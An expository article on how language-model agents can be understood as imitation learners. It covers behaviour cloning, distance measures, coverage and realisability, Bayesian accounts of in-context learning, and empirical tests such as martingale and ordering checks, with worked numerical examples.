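# Theoretical accounts of imitation learning by language-model agents

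## In what sense does a language-model agent imitate?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, web clicks or calls to other software, by writing text that a surrounding program carries out. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as approximating the behaviour of one or more proficient agents from data about that behaviour. Language models learn by predicting text, some of which records people or other programs doing things. If this prediction counts as imitation, theorems first proved with robots and simple games in mind may also apply to agents that write code, depending on what exactly the agent imitates.

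### One agent and one bug

Moto is a Python library that stands in for Amazon's cloud services during testing. A user reported that a request for the security rules of one group returned the rules of every group. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training data for software agents, follows an agent through the repair. Shortened, the record runs like this:

| Turn | What the agent writes | What the environment returns |
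|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the file that handles the request | Line 197 reads the filter with `_get_param("Filter")` |
| 2 | Search the file for how a neighbouring function reads its filters | Line 186 uses `_filters_from_querystring()` |
| 3 | Open the file that defines this helper | The helper's code |
| 4 | Search the other handlers for the helper | They nearly all use it |
| 5 | Replace the call on line 197 | File changed |
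| 6 | Run the tests | Tests pass |
| 7 | Submit the patch | End |

The record from the user's report to the submitted patch is a **trajectory**. At turn $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which consists of the report, everything the agent has written so far and everything the environment has returned. The agent adds a response $y_t$, usually some reasoning and one command. A **policy**, written $\pi(y_t \mid h_t)$, gives the probability of each possible response after each history. The **horizon** $H$ is the number of decisions in the trajectory, which is seven here. The **reward** is a score for the trajectory. If the reward is 1 when the patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected reward $J(\pi)$ is its pass rate.

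The **demonstrator**, $\pi^\star$, is the policy whose recorded behaviour the learner copies. Much of the literature calls it the "expert", although it need not perform well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows it to be any policy. The learner sees only the records, never the reward. The performance gap $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$ measures its success, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy it learns.

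**Behaviour cloning** is the simplest way to get such a policy. It uses ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of history and response to fit a policy that gives the recorded responses high probability, without querying the demonstrator further. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavior cloning" as another name for the supervised fine-tuning that most language agents receive, and *From Patches to Trajectories* describes its own training the same way.

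### Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning

Ordinary language modelling fits the same definitions if one takes smaller steps. Let the state be the text so far and the action be the next token (a word or piece of a word). The "environment" then does nothing except append the token. For a prompt $z$ and tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_H$, the probability of the whole continuation factorises:

$$\pi(a_1,\ldots,a_H \mid z) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid z, a_1,\ldots,a_{h-1}).$$

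The log loss is minus the logarithm of this product, so it is a sum with one term per token. Suppose a model gives the three recorded tokens of a short command the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The command then has probability 0.36, and the log loss is $0.105 + 0.693 + 0.223 = 1.02$, which is $-\ln 0.36$. Language-model training lowers this sum over a large body of text, and behaviour cloning with log loss lowers the same sum over recorded decisions. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) work through the equivalence term by term in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, and Foster and colleagues state it for pretraining.

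Any probability distribution over texts can be factorised in this way. The identity therefore applies to every text-prediction problem, which makes it safe but rather uninformative.

### What the environment adds

In the moto trajectory the agent wrote only the middle column. The file contents and test results came from the environment, and those tokens are not actions. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy therefore has two kinds of factor:

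$$P^{\pi}(\tau) = P(d)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_t \mid h_t, y_t),$$

where $d$ is the user's report and $o_t$ is what the environment returns. After taking logarithms, the terms for $d$ and $o_t$ do not contain $\pi$. They are the same for every candidate policy and so cannot affect which one fits best. Foster and colleagues use this to show that fitting the actions alone already amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of whole trajectories, with no model of the environment.

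Training practice mostly matches the algebra. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Master* (2026) both exclude tool outputs from the loss. But the algebra treats the policy and the environment as separate, whereas a language model uses the same weights to predict both actions and observations, so training on the observations can change the actions. Zhang and colleagues use this effect deliberately. Their models first learn to predict what follows an action, then learn to copy the demonstrator, and they do better than models that only copy. The extra data included outcomes of the agent's own trial actions, however, so the result does not isolate the effect of predicting observations. Pretraining normally doesn't separate actions from observations, so a model trained on a pasted terminal session learns to predict both the commands and their output.

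An agent's decisions can also be counted by turn or by token. Trajectories in one version of the data for *From Patches to Trajectories* average 72.5 turns and about 64,000 tokens, presumably including environment output. The log loss is the same on either count, because a turn's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. Other quantities depend on the unit. For example, a model that gives each token of a 200-token turn probability 0.99 gives the exact turn a probability of only $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. Similarly, if a theorem's bound contains the number of decisions $H$, then $H$ might be 72 or tens of thousands for the same piece of work.

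### Three places where demonstrations enter

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats pretraining as imitation by maximum likelihood. On this view, the demonstrator is everyone who wrote the text. A web page demonstrates writing, but only sometimes the work it describes. A repository's history, for example, shows the files before and after each change but not the searches and false starts in between. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis reserve the word "demonstrations" for records that include actions and call records of states alone "observations", from which a learner must infer what was done. Much of what pretraining offers about software work probably consists of observations in this sense. Generalisation in pretraining means predicting unseen text from the same sources, which falls well short of finishing an unseen task.

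In fine-tuning on trajectories, the demonstrator is often another language model. Ludwig and colleagues used some 313,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, to train models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. *SWE-Next* (2026) took 3,700 from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. (People often call this distillation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis reserve that word for matching the teacher's full probabilities, and copying sampled actions is imitation in their sense.)

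Filtering the training data changes which demonstrator the agent imitates. If we keep only trajectories that pass the tests, the demonstrator is the teacher on its successful runs. *SWE-Lego* (2026) also drops from the loss any steps that produced execution errors. For example, say the teacher chooses commands A and B equally often after some history, and A produces an error 40% of the time while B never does. Out of 100 recorded choices, 30 As and 50 Bs remain. The fitted policy will then choose A with probability 0.375, which no demonstrator ever did.

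For a coding agent, generalisation means handling new issues, new repositories or new programming languages, and one can measure the performance gap between imitator and teacher. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real Python issues with tests. When allowed to run code, the Qwen teacher resolves 69.6% of them, and the 32-billion-parameter imitator of Ludwig and colleagues resolves 62.2%, a gap of 7.4 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual the figures are 54.7% and 44.1%, a gap of 10.6 points. This is decent transfer, given that all the fine-tuning trajectories were in Python, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the demonstrations, since the base model had already been pretrained.

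The last place an agent can imitate is in the prompt. A user may paste in two solved tickets and ask for a third, and the examples change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. The demonstrator is whoever produced the examples, and generalisation means inferring the task from a few of them and acting suitably in a new case. Calling this "imitation" is more of a hypothesis than it is elsewhere, because nobody minimises a loss on the examples in the prompt, and what the trained network does with them is an empirical question. The prompt also contains the agent's own earlier turns in much the same format as other people's, so the agent may wrongly treat its own actions as evidence.

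### Why a good predictor may act badly

Suppose the demonstrator in the moto case always looks for the fault in the request handler. An imitator matches it everywhere except at that one decision, where it chooses the handler or the backend code with equal probability. The imitator's extra log loss over the entire trajectory is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With 64,000 tokens, that is about 0.00001 per token, too small to notice on a training curve. If the wrong choice always ends in failure, the imitator's pass rate is half the demonstrator's.

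This choice actually arose in *From Patches to Trajectories*. Without guidance, the teacher model went to the backend, took about a hundred more steps there and broke an existing test.

A model can also have a poor log loss while closely matching the demonstrator. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a demonstrator that gives one of two answers only rarely. If the rare answer has probability 0.01 and the learner has 50 records, there is a probability of $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ that the rare answer never appears in them. In that case, the best-fitting model gives it probability zero, so the model's expected log loss on new data is infinite, although it differs from the demonstrator in only one case out of a hundred. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, a better log loss sometimes went with a lower success rate when the model drew many answers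 and kept the best.

Predictors are usually tested by their loss on recorded histories, but an agent in use continues histories that it partly wrote itself. Arora and colleagues found with GPT-2, now an old model, that this loss does not capture the resulting errors. How such errors grow with the length of a task is a separate question.

The demonstrator may also have bad habits. *From Patches to Trajectories* collected trajectories in the usual way, by keeping those that passed the tests. Of these, 7.6% from one teacher and 9.3% from another had reached their 100-step limit without finishing normally, which a perfect imitator would copy too. Students do seem to pick up such habits. A model trained on tidier trajectories produced runs that were 10.3% shorter and re-read files 19.5% less than those of a model trained on the ordinary ones. This is some of the better evidence that "imitation"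 describes more than the training objective, though it comes from one family of student models in one agent framework.

### Measuring how far apart two policies are

A guarantee about behaviour needs a measure of distance that bears on reward. Two are standard. Both compare the probabilities $P(\tau)$ and $Q(\tau)$ that two policies give to whole trajectories. **Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences, and the squared **Hellinger distance** compares square roots:

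$$D_{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_\tau |P(\tau) - Q(\tau)|, \qquad D_H^2 = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

(Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of the second sum as well, which matters when comparing constants between theorems.)

Suppose there are two outcomes, pass and fail. If the demonstrator passes with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.8, total variation is $\tfrac12(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$, and the squared Hellinger distance is $(0.949 - 0.894)^2 + (0.316 - 0.447)^2 \approx 0.020$. If the demonstrator always passes and the imitator passes with probability 0.9, total variation is still 0.1, but the squared Hellinger distance rises to about 0.103. Hellinger distance gives heavy weight to any outcome that one policy produces and the other never does, but it stays finite. For the rare answer to which the model of Chen and colleagues gave zero probability,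 the squared distance is about 0.01, while the log loss was infinite.

Total variation and Hellinger distance bound each other, since $D_{TV}^2 \le D_H^2 \le 2D_{TV}$. Total variation has the more direct meaning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the state contains the full history, it equals the largest performance gap that any reward between 0 and 1 could produce. Log-loss training controls Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues show that the square of this distance shrinks in proportion to one over the number of recorded trajectories, for a finite set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator.

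A small distance between the imitator's and demonstrator's trajectory distributions guarantees a small gap in performance, but the gap can also be small when the distance is large. If the demonstrator always types `grep -n` where the imitator always types `grep -rn`, they never produce the same trajectory, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, even though their pass rates could be identical. Foster and colleagues leave open whether distance between trajectories is a suitable stand-in for real-world performance.

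### Realisability and coverage

**Realisability** is the condition that the candidate policies include the demonstrator, which means that with some setting of its weights, the model would behave exactly as the demonstrator does. Rohatgi and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this condition holds. A model of limited size may be unable to represent the distribution of all internet text, and a small student may be unable to represent a large teacher. The 480-billion-parameter teacher and its 7-billion-parameter student seem to be an example of the second problem.

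Realisability can also fail when the demonstrator knew something that the record leaves out. *From Patches to Trajectories* in effect tests this. Its procedure for improving trajectories uses the developer's real fix, which the student never receives, and a check rejects any step that the visible history does not justify. Without the check, the student learned to take steps that only knowledge of the fix could justify, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%.

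**Coverage** is the assumption that the situations an agent meets in use were likely enough to appear in its training data. A model might be able to represent a demonstrator's way of repairing Rust programs and still learn nothing about it from records that contain only Python. Zhang and colleagues regard poor coverage as the main weakness of current demonstrations, which capture a narrow range of situations and seldom show what happens after a mistake.

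Chen and colleagues use "coverage" for a related property of the trained model. Their coverage profile is the chance that the model gives a response drawn from the demonstrator at most $1/N$ of the probability the demonstrator gives it. If that chance is small for $N = 50$, drawing on the order of 50 attempts from the model and keeping the best should usually recover what the demonstrator could do. This result still holds only if the training data covered the task.

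### The case against calling it imitation

The "demonstrator" that a language model imitates when it learns from web text is not a real author. Suppose half the authors in a corpus are careful and run the tests after 90% of their edits, while the other half are hasty and do so after 10%. After the first edit in a new document, the best prediction gives a 0.5 probability that the author runs the tests. If the tests run, the author is probably careful, and the prediction for the next edit rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, although each author's own rate stays at 90% or 10%.

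The theorems still apply when the demonstrator is a mixture of authors, because they need only a conditional distribution over actions, and a mixture supplies one. But matching the mixture guarantees only its average performance. If careful authors solve 80% of their problems and hasty ones 30%, an agent that perfectly matches an equal mixture of the two will solve 55%. Getting the careful authors' policy requires selecting it through the prompt or further training. Describing pretraining as imitation is therefore correct but not very informative. The description is much more informative for fine-tuning on trajectories, where a definite policy produced the records and one can measure its pass rate.

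The other objection is that present agents also learn from reward. Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure as pretraining by prediction, then further training, typically reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a score determines which become more likely. *SWE-Master* applies this kind of further training to its imitation-trained model. Ludwig and colleagues compare open software agents, including some trained on demonstrations, some on reward and some on both. Zhang and colleagues, whose work also covers websites and multi-step tool use, find that most language agents still depend on demonstrations, because a web page often gives no reliable sign that a form was filled in correctly. So how much agents learn by imitation varies with how easily a program can check the result.

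Once reward has changed the weights, the final policy no longer minimises log loss on any set of records, so a theorem about the minimiser does not apply to it directly. By then an agent may do better than its demonstrators, which is not the goal of plain behaviour cloning. The theory still describes the policy from which reward training starts, and this matters because scoring can select good attempts only if the model sometimes makes them. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for drawing many answers and keeping the best. They say the role of coverage in reinforcement learning is less well understood.

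## How does a model combine the demonstrations in its prompt?

The best-developed explanation of in-context learning is Bayesian. Training text comes from many sources that behave differently, so predicting it well requires inferring which source produced the text so far. Demonstrations in a prompt are evidence about the source. This account gives exact formulas for an ideal predictor, which trained models only partly match.

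### Averaging over latent tasks

Assume that every training document has a latent task $z$ behind it, which may be a goal, an environment or an author. The task has prior probability $p(z)$ and fixes the probabilities of everything in the document. A prompt contains demonstrations $D$ and a new situation $x$, and the model must predict the response $y$. If the new situation carries no information about the task, and the demonstrations matter only through the task, then

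$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_z p(z \mid D)\, p(y \mid x, z), \qquad p(z \mid D) = \frac{p(z)\,p(D \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,p(D \mid z')}.$$

The first equation averages the tasks' policies, weighted by each task's posterior probability, which is Bayesian model averaging. The second equation computes these weights by Bayes' rule, so a task gains weight if the demonstrations were likely under it. If a demonstration is a whole trajectory, $p(D \mid z)$ contains one factor for each recorded action. The environment's responses also count as evidence if $z$ includes the environment. Otherwise their probabilities cancel, as they do when one fits a policy to trajectories.

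Nobody has to build Bayes' rule into the network for this to hold, because log loss already favours it. Suppose the true probabilities of the next response are $p$ and a model predicts $q$. The model's expected log loss then exceeds the lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero only when $q = p$. A model with the lowest possible loss on the training text must therefore predict with the average above. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short derivation of this kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, prove the averaging formula for any perfectly pretrained model, whatever its architecture. "Perfectly" is a strong word here, since it means that the model's predictions equal the true conditional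 probabilities, including those for unusual prompts.

### An example with two kinds of demonstrator

Suppose 80% of the developers in a training corpus are "editors", who run the tests before changing any code on 30% of their tickets. The other 20% are "testers", who do so on 90% of theirs. A prompt shows several tickets solved by one developer, who ran the tests first every time.

| Demonstrations so far | Posterior probability of a tester | Predicted probability of "tests first" |
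|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

For the last row, the weight of the testers is $0.2 \times 0.9^3 = 0.1458$ and that of the editors is $0.8 \times 0.3^3 = 0.0216$. The posterior probability of a tester is therefore $0.1458 / 0.1674 = 0.87$, and the prediction is $0.87 \times 0.9 + 0.13 \times 0.3 = 0.82$. As with the careful and hasty authors, the prediction matches neither group's actual rate. If the fourth demonstration started with an edit, the posterior probability of a tester would drop to 0.49 and the prediction to 0.59.

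### Telling the true task apart

Few documents jump from the end of one solved ticket to the start of an unrelated one, as a prompt made of several tickets does, and the jump might affect the model's inference about the task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out when this does no harm in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. The latent task, which they call a concept, determines the probabilities of moving between states. A prompt consists of $n$ independent examples of $k$ tokens each, all from the true concept $\theta^\star$ and separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

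Their condition is that, for every other concept $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^\star \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side is the average evidence that one example provides against $\theta$, summed over its tokens. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter. If the condition holds, the weight of every wrong concept approaches zero as $n$ grows, and the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one.

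In the example above, one ticket from a tester provides on average $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.79$ units of evidence against the editors. If the joins between tickets can contribute at most 0.5 units of misleading evidence, the total evidence favors the testers once there are enough tickets. If they can contribute 1 unit, the theorem gives no guarantee. Longer examples help because each additional token that differs between the concepts adds to the left side of the condition, and agent trajectories contain many such tokens. When two concepts are too similar for the condition to hold, Xie and colleagues show under further assumptions that confusing them adds little error, and less as the examples get longer.

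Besides a hidden Markov model, the theorem assumes that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, that the true concept is one of those in the training data, and that every move between states is possible under that concept. The guarantee is also for the limit of infinitely many examples, whereas an agent's prompt often has room for only one or two trajectories.

### Why a rare task is costly

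For a limited number of examples there is a simpler result. Let $r_{1:t}$ be the demonstrators' responses in $t$ successive examples, with the situations taken as given. The average predictor's probability for all of them is a sum over tasks, and one term in the sum belongs to the true task $z^\star$. Hence $p(r_{1:t}) \ge p(z^\star)\, p(r_{1:t} \mid z^\star)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

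$$\frac{1}{t}\Big[\log p(r_{1:t} \mid z^\star) - \log p(r_{1:t})\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{p(z^\star)}.$$

The left side of the bound is the average log-loss regret, which is how much worse the model predicts, per example, than a predictor that knew the task from the start. The bound comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measure regret against the task that fits best in hindsight, so they also assume that the true task is the best-fitting one.

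With the testers' prior of 0.2, the total regret cannot exceed $\ln 5 = 1.61$. After the three demonstrations above, it is 1.47, or 0.49 per example, compared with a per-example bound of 0.54. After ten such demonstrations, the total is almost exactly 1.61, so the bound is tight here.

The lower the model's prior on the demonstrated behaviour, the more demonstrations it needs before it predicts that behaviour. Each ticket that starts with the tests triples the odds in favour of a tester. From a prior of 0.2, two tickets are enough to make a tester more likely than not. If only one developer in a thousand were a tester, it would take seven, and until then the model would predict mostly like an editor. The bound on total regret would rise to $\ln 1000 = 6.9$. A company's private coding conventions may well be this rare in pretraining data or rarer. Still, the bound grows only with the logarithm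 of the rarity and does not increase with the number of demonstrations.

All this assumes perfect pretraining. For a model with some pretraining error, Zhang and colleagues add a term proportional to that error, with a coverage factor $\kappa$. They assume that no prompt is more than $\kappa$ times as likely in use as it was in pretraining. Unlike the first term, this one does not shrink as the user adds demonstrations. The whole bound applies only to predicting what demonstrators do next. An agent acting by itself may lose a lot of reward even when its log-loss regret is small, as happened with the missed choice in the moto repair.

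### Averaging policies or following one demonstrator

For a single response, sampling from the averaged prediction is the same as drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and sampling a response from it, as Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. In the example, the agent runs the tests first with probability 0.82 under either procedure.

An agent that draws one demonstrator and follows it throughout can behave differently over several decisions from an agent that samples from the average of the demonstrators at each decision. Suppose half the demonstrators keep their settings in `config.yaml` and half in `settings.toml`. The first agent will write to one of these files and later read from the same one. The second will sample from the same 50:50 average each time, so it will look in the wrong file half the time, which no demonstrator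 did.

A language model can avoid this because its own first command is part of the history. Once it has written to `config.yaml`, only the demonstrators who use that file keep any posterior weight. If the environment behaves the same under every task, sampling step by step with these updates gives the same distribution over trajectories as drawing one demonstrator at the start. The model stays consistent by treating its own command as if a demonstrator had issued it, which can go wrong when the environment behaves differently across tasks.

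Ren and colleagues contrast sampling a hypothesis with always following the most probable one. After three demonstrations, an agent that does the latter always follows the testers, who run the tests first with probability 0.9. An agent that always takes the most likely action under the average (a weighted majority vote among the demonstrators) would run the tests first every time. The same posterior can therefore produce test-first rates of 82%, 90% or 100%, depending on how the agent turns it into actions.

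*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) bases its theory of agents in repeated games on the assumption that they sample from a posterior instead of picking the action with the highest expected reward. The paper cites experiments in which models' choices did not follow from the probabilities they stated. These experiments make sampling the more plausible assumption, but they don't show that models sample from a correct posterior.

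### How close can training come?

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study this for regression, where each prompt lists inputs together with noisy outputs of an unknown function. The functions come from several families, such as straight lines and polynomials. Under squared loss, the expected error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{in-context error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

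The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the trained model's prediction and the Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after the demonstrations, and it is the same for every model. Suppose a model must estimate how often the developer in the earlier example runs the tests first, which is either 0.9 or 0.3. After three demonstrations, the posterior variance is $0.87 \times 0.13 \times 0.6^2 \approx 0.040$. A model that predicts 0.75 instead of the Bayesian 0.82 adds a Bayes gap of about 0.005. More pretraining could remove the Bayes gap, but only more demonstrations can reduce the posterior variance.

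The paper proves that, if the network is large enough, the Bayes gap shrinks with the number of pretraining prompts and partly with their length. Uncertainty about the family of functions falls to zero exponentially fast as the number of examples grows, leaving only the difficulty of the particular problem. If the inputs in use differ from those in training, the bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions.

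The theorem is about a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, so its result is narrower than the word "provably" in the title suggests. Equal attention means the order of the examples cannot affect the output, whereas real language models are sensitive to order. An agent's decisions also depend on each other, unlike independent regression examples.

Transformers seem able to perform Bayesian inference when trained for it. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained them on synthetic datasets and got posterior samples very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method. So the architecture is probably not the main obstacle, but the result is weak evidence about what pretraining on ordinary text produces.

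### Tests for inconsistent beliefs

It is hard to check directly whether a language model is Bayesian, because nobody knows its prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a property that holds for every prior. If the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for any later one:

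$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

Data that a model samples from its own forecast contain no new information, so they should not change the forecast on average. This is the martingale property. In the example, the forecast after three demonstrations is 0.82. Suppose the model samples a fourth demonstration from this forecast. With probability 0.82 it starts with the tests, and the next forecast is 0.87. With probability 0.18 it starts with an edit, and the next forecast is 0.59. The average of the next forecast is $0.82 \times 0.87 + 0.18 \times 0.59 \approx 0.82$, the same as before.

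Falck and colleagues gave language models a series of observations, had them continue the series many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. The observations were biased coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, or short sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. The language models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several from GPT-3 to GPT-4, all now old.

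With 50 coin flips in the prompt and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian. GPT-4 was the main exception, possibly because of its instruction tuning. With continuations of 100 flips, failures became more frequent. On the bell-curve numbers, all models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the reported test, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patients. The authors also measured how fast uncertainty shrank with more data, and found it too slow in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. (Kang nevertheless lists their paper among the findings that language models are Bayesian in-context learners.)

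The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence because, as Falck and colleagues note, small lapses accumulate. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction with probability 1% at each step, at least one departure occurs in 22% of continuations of length 25 and in 63% of those of length 100. The failures on short bell-curve and patient data are harder to explain this way. The failures on long continuations still matter for agents, because their trajectories are far longer than 100 tokens.

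More recent work uses ordinary questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. They tentatively attribute the settling to a feedback loop in which the model conditions on a summary of its own uncertainty. If they are right, the later answers agree because the model relies on its earlier ones, and they could equally settle on a wrong belief.

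*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a related test for agents that reason in writing before they act. The test measures whether the model's stated belief before reasoning predicts the direction in which that belief changes after reasoning. If the model reasons as a Bayesian, its earlier belief should not predict the direction of the change.

### The order of the examples

The demonstrations enter the averaging formula as a product, so their order makes no difference there, but it does matter for language models. Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic text from five concepts and then showed them the same four examples in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders. This result is enough to show that the models are not Bayesian, if "Bayesian" means computing the exact posterior.

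Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this and defend a weaker claim. They argue that a predictor's departures from the Bayesian prediction matter to the extent that they add log loss. They prove that the extra log loss, averaged over all orders, equals the extra log loss of the order-averaged prediction plus a penalty for using just one order. For example, suppose the correct probability of "tests first" is 0.82, and a model predicts 0.9 with the examples in one order and 0.7 in the other. The average extra log loss is 0.034. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.8, which adds only 0.001, so nearly all of the extra loss comes from order.

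By this measure, the departures were small. Given 256 examples of a random sequence of zeros and ones, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had log losses 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian predictor's. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, averaging the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions over 16 orders improved log loss by 0.002 and left accuracy at about 70%.

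Chlon and colleagues also traced the variance between demonstration orders to position information. When they changed this information in the 7-billion-parameter model so that every demonstration appeared to be in the same position, the variance fell by a factor of about 21 and log loss rose slightly. Small transformers trained without any position information showed no such variance.

This is a good defence of language models as predictors, but it is less convincing for agents, because a tiny difference in log loss can reverse an action. Suppose the correct probability of an action is 0.5 and the model assigns it 0.55 or 0.45, depending on the order of the demonstrations. The error adds only 0.005 to the average log loss, but an agent that takes the most likely action will make opposite choices in the two cases. Averaging over orders could help when a prompt contains several complete trajectories.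 The steps within each trajectory have to stay in sequence, however, and Chlon and colleagues warn against averaging wherever order is part of the task.

### Are models running some other learning algorithm?

The main rival account is that a transformer runs a general learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues review work by Akyürek, von Oswald, Bai, Dai and their respective colleagues, according to which transformers can carry out gradient descent or least-squares fitting as they process a prompt. On this view, the network fits a rule to the demonstrations, much as fine-tuning would, and doesn't need a stock of known tasks. Zhang and colleagues object that most of these results show only that a transformer can run such algorithms, and that pretrained language models may not actually do so.

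The accounts overlap. For linear functions with normally distributed coefficients and noise, least squares with a suitable penalty on large coefficients gives exactly the Bayesian average, so testing the model's best guess cannot distinguish the theories in this case. Fan treats the two accounts as complementary, with the Bayesian formula describing the target and gradient steps as one way to approach it.

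A fitted line gives only a best guess, whereas a Bayesian prediction also includes uncertainty, which is greater when there are few examples. Uncertainty is therefore one way to tell them apart. Chlon and colleagues compared both with Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities for the next digit in a list of number pairs. With four examples, the model was closer to the Bayesian prediction in 95% of prompts. They also tested how well simple counting matched the models' predictions on sequences of symbols. Observed frequencies fitted much worse than their Bayesian reference when examples were few. Adding one to every count fitted about as well as the reference, as expected, since this is itself the Bayesian rule for a uniform prior. The results therefore rule out only the crudest alternatives to the Bayesian account.

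New tasks offer another test. Bayesian averaging can never give weight to a task whose prior is zero, while a general learning algorithm might learn it from the examples. Xie and colleagues' small transformers failed on concepts that were absent from their training data, as the Bayesian account predicts, but they had seen only five concepts. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues in which wrong answers in the examples did not make language models perform worse. A system that fitted a rule to those examples would presumably learn the wrong rule, so this looks more like recognising a familiar task. Large models quite possibly do some of both.

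### Whole trajectories as examples

Most of these tests use numbers or short questions. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, put complete agent trajectories in the prompt. Their benchmark, AppWorld, simulates nine everyday apps for email, payments, shopping and the like, and an agent completes a user's request by writing code that calls them. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The demonstrations were mostly its own: the authors let it retry 147 training tasks, using solved tasks as examples for the rest, and kept the trajectories that passed an automatic check. This gave them 141. On 168 new tasks, the results were:

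| Trajectories in the prompt | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all three variants solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One, written by hand, always the same | 50.6% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One, random | 58.9% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One, most similar to the new task | 64.0% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two, random | 58.9% | 33.9% | 13.8 |
| Two, chosen together | 65.8% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

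"Most similar" means that the task descriptions had similar numerical representations. "Chosen together" means that the two descriptions jointly covered as much of the new one as possible, which avoids picking two near-copies.

A random trajectory from another task raised the success rate by 24 points. It cannot have contained much information about the user's goal, so the benefit must come from what all the tasks share, such as how to find an app's documentation and call its functions. In Bayesian terms, the agent uses the demonstration to infer which environment it is in and how to work there. One random trajectory is enough for that, so a second should add little, and adding one did not change the success rate. Using a relevant trajectory instead of a random one added about five points. With the chosen pair, the agent solved about three more tasks than with the best single trajectory,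 a gain of less than two points that could be chance. The share of scenarios in which it solved all three variants rose by nine points, which suggests that well-chosen examples mainly make the agent more consistent.

This fits the Bayesian account but hardly tests it, because Gupta and colleagues measured success and did not compare the agent's action probabilities with a posterior. An agent that simply copied useful function calls from the examples would show much the same pattern. Deliberate selection also complicates the theory, which treats demonstrations as random draws from the task and has no term for why someone chose a particular pair.

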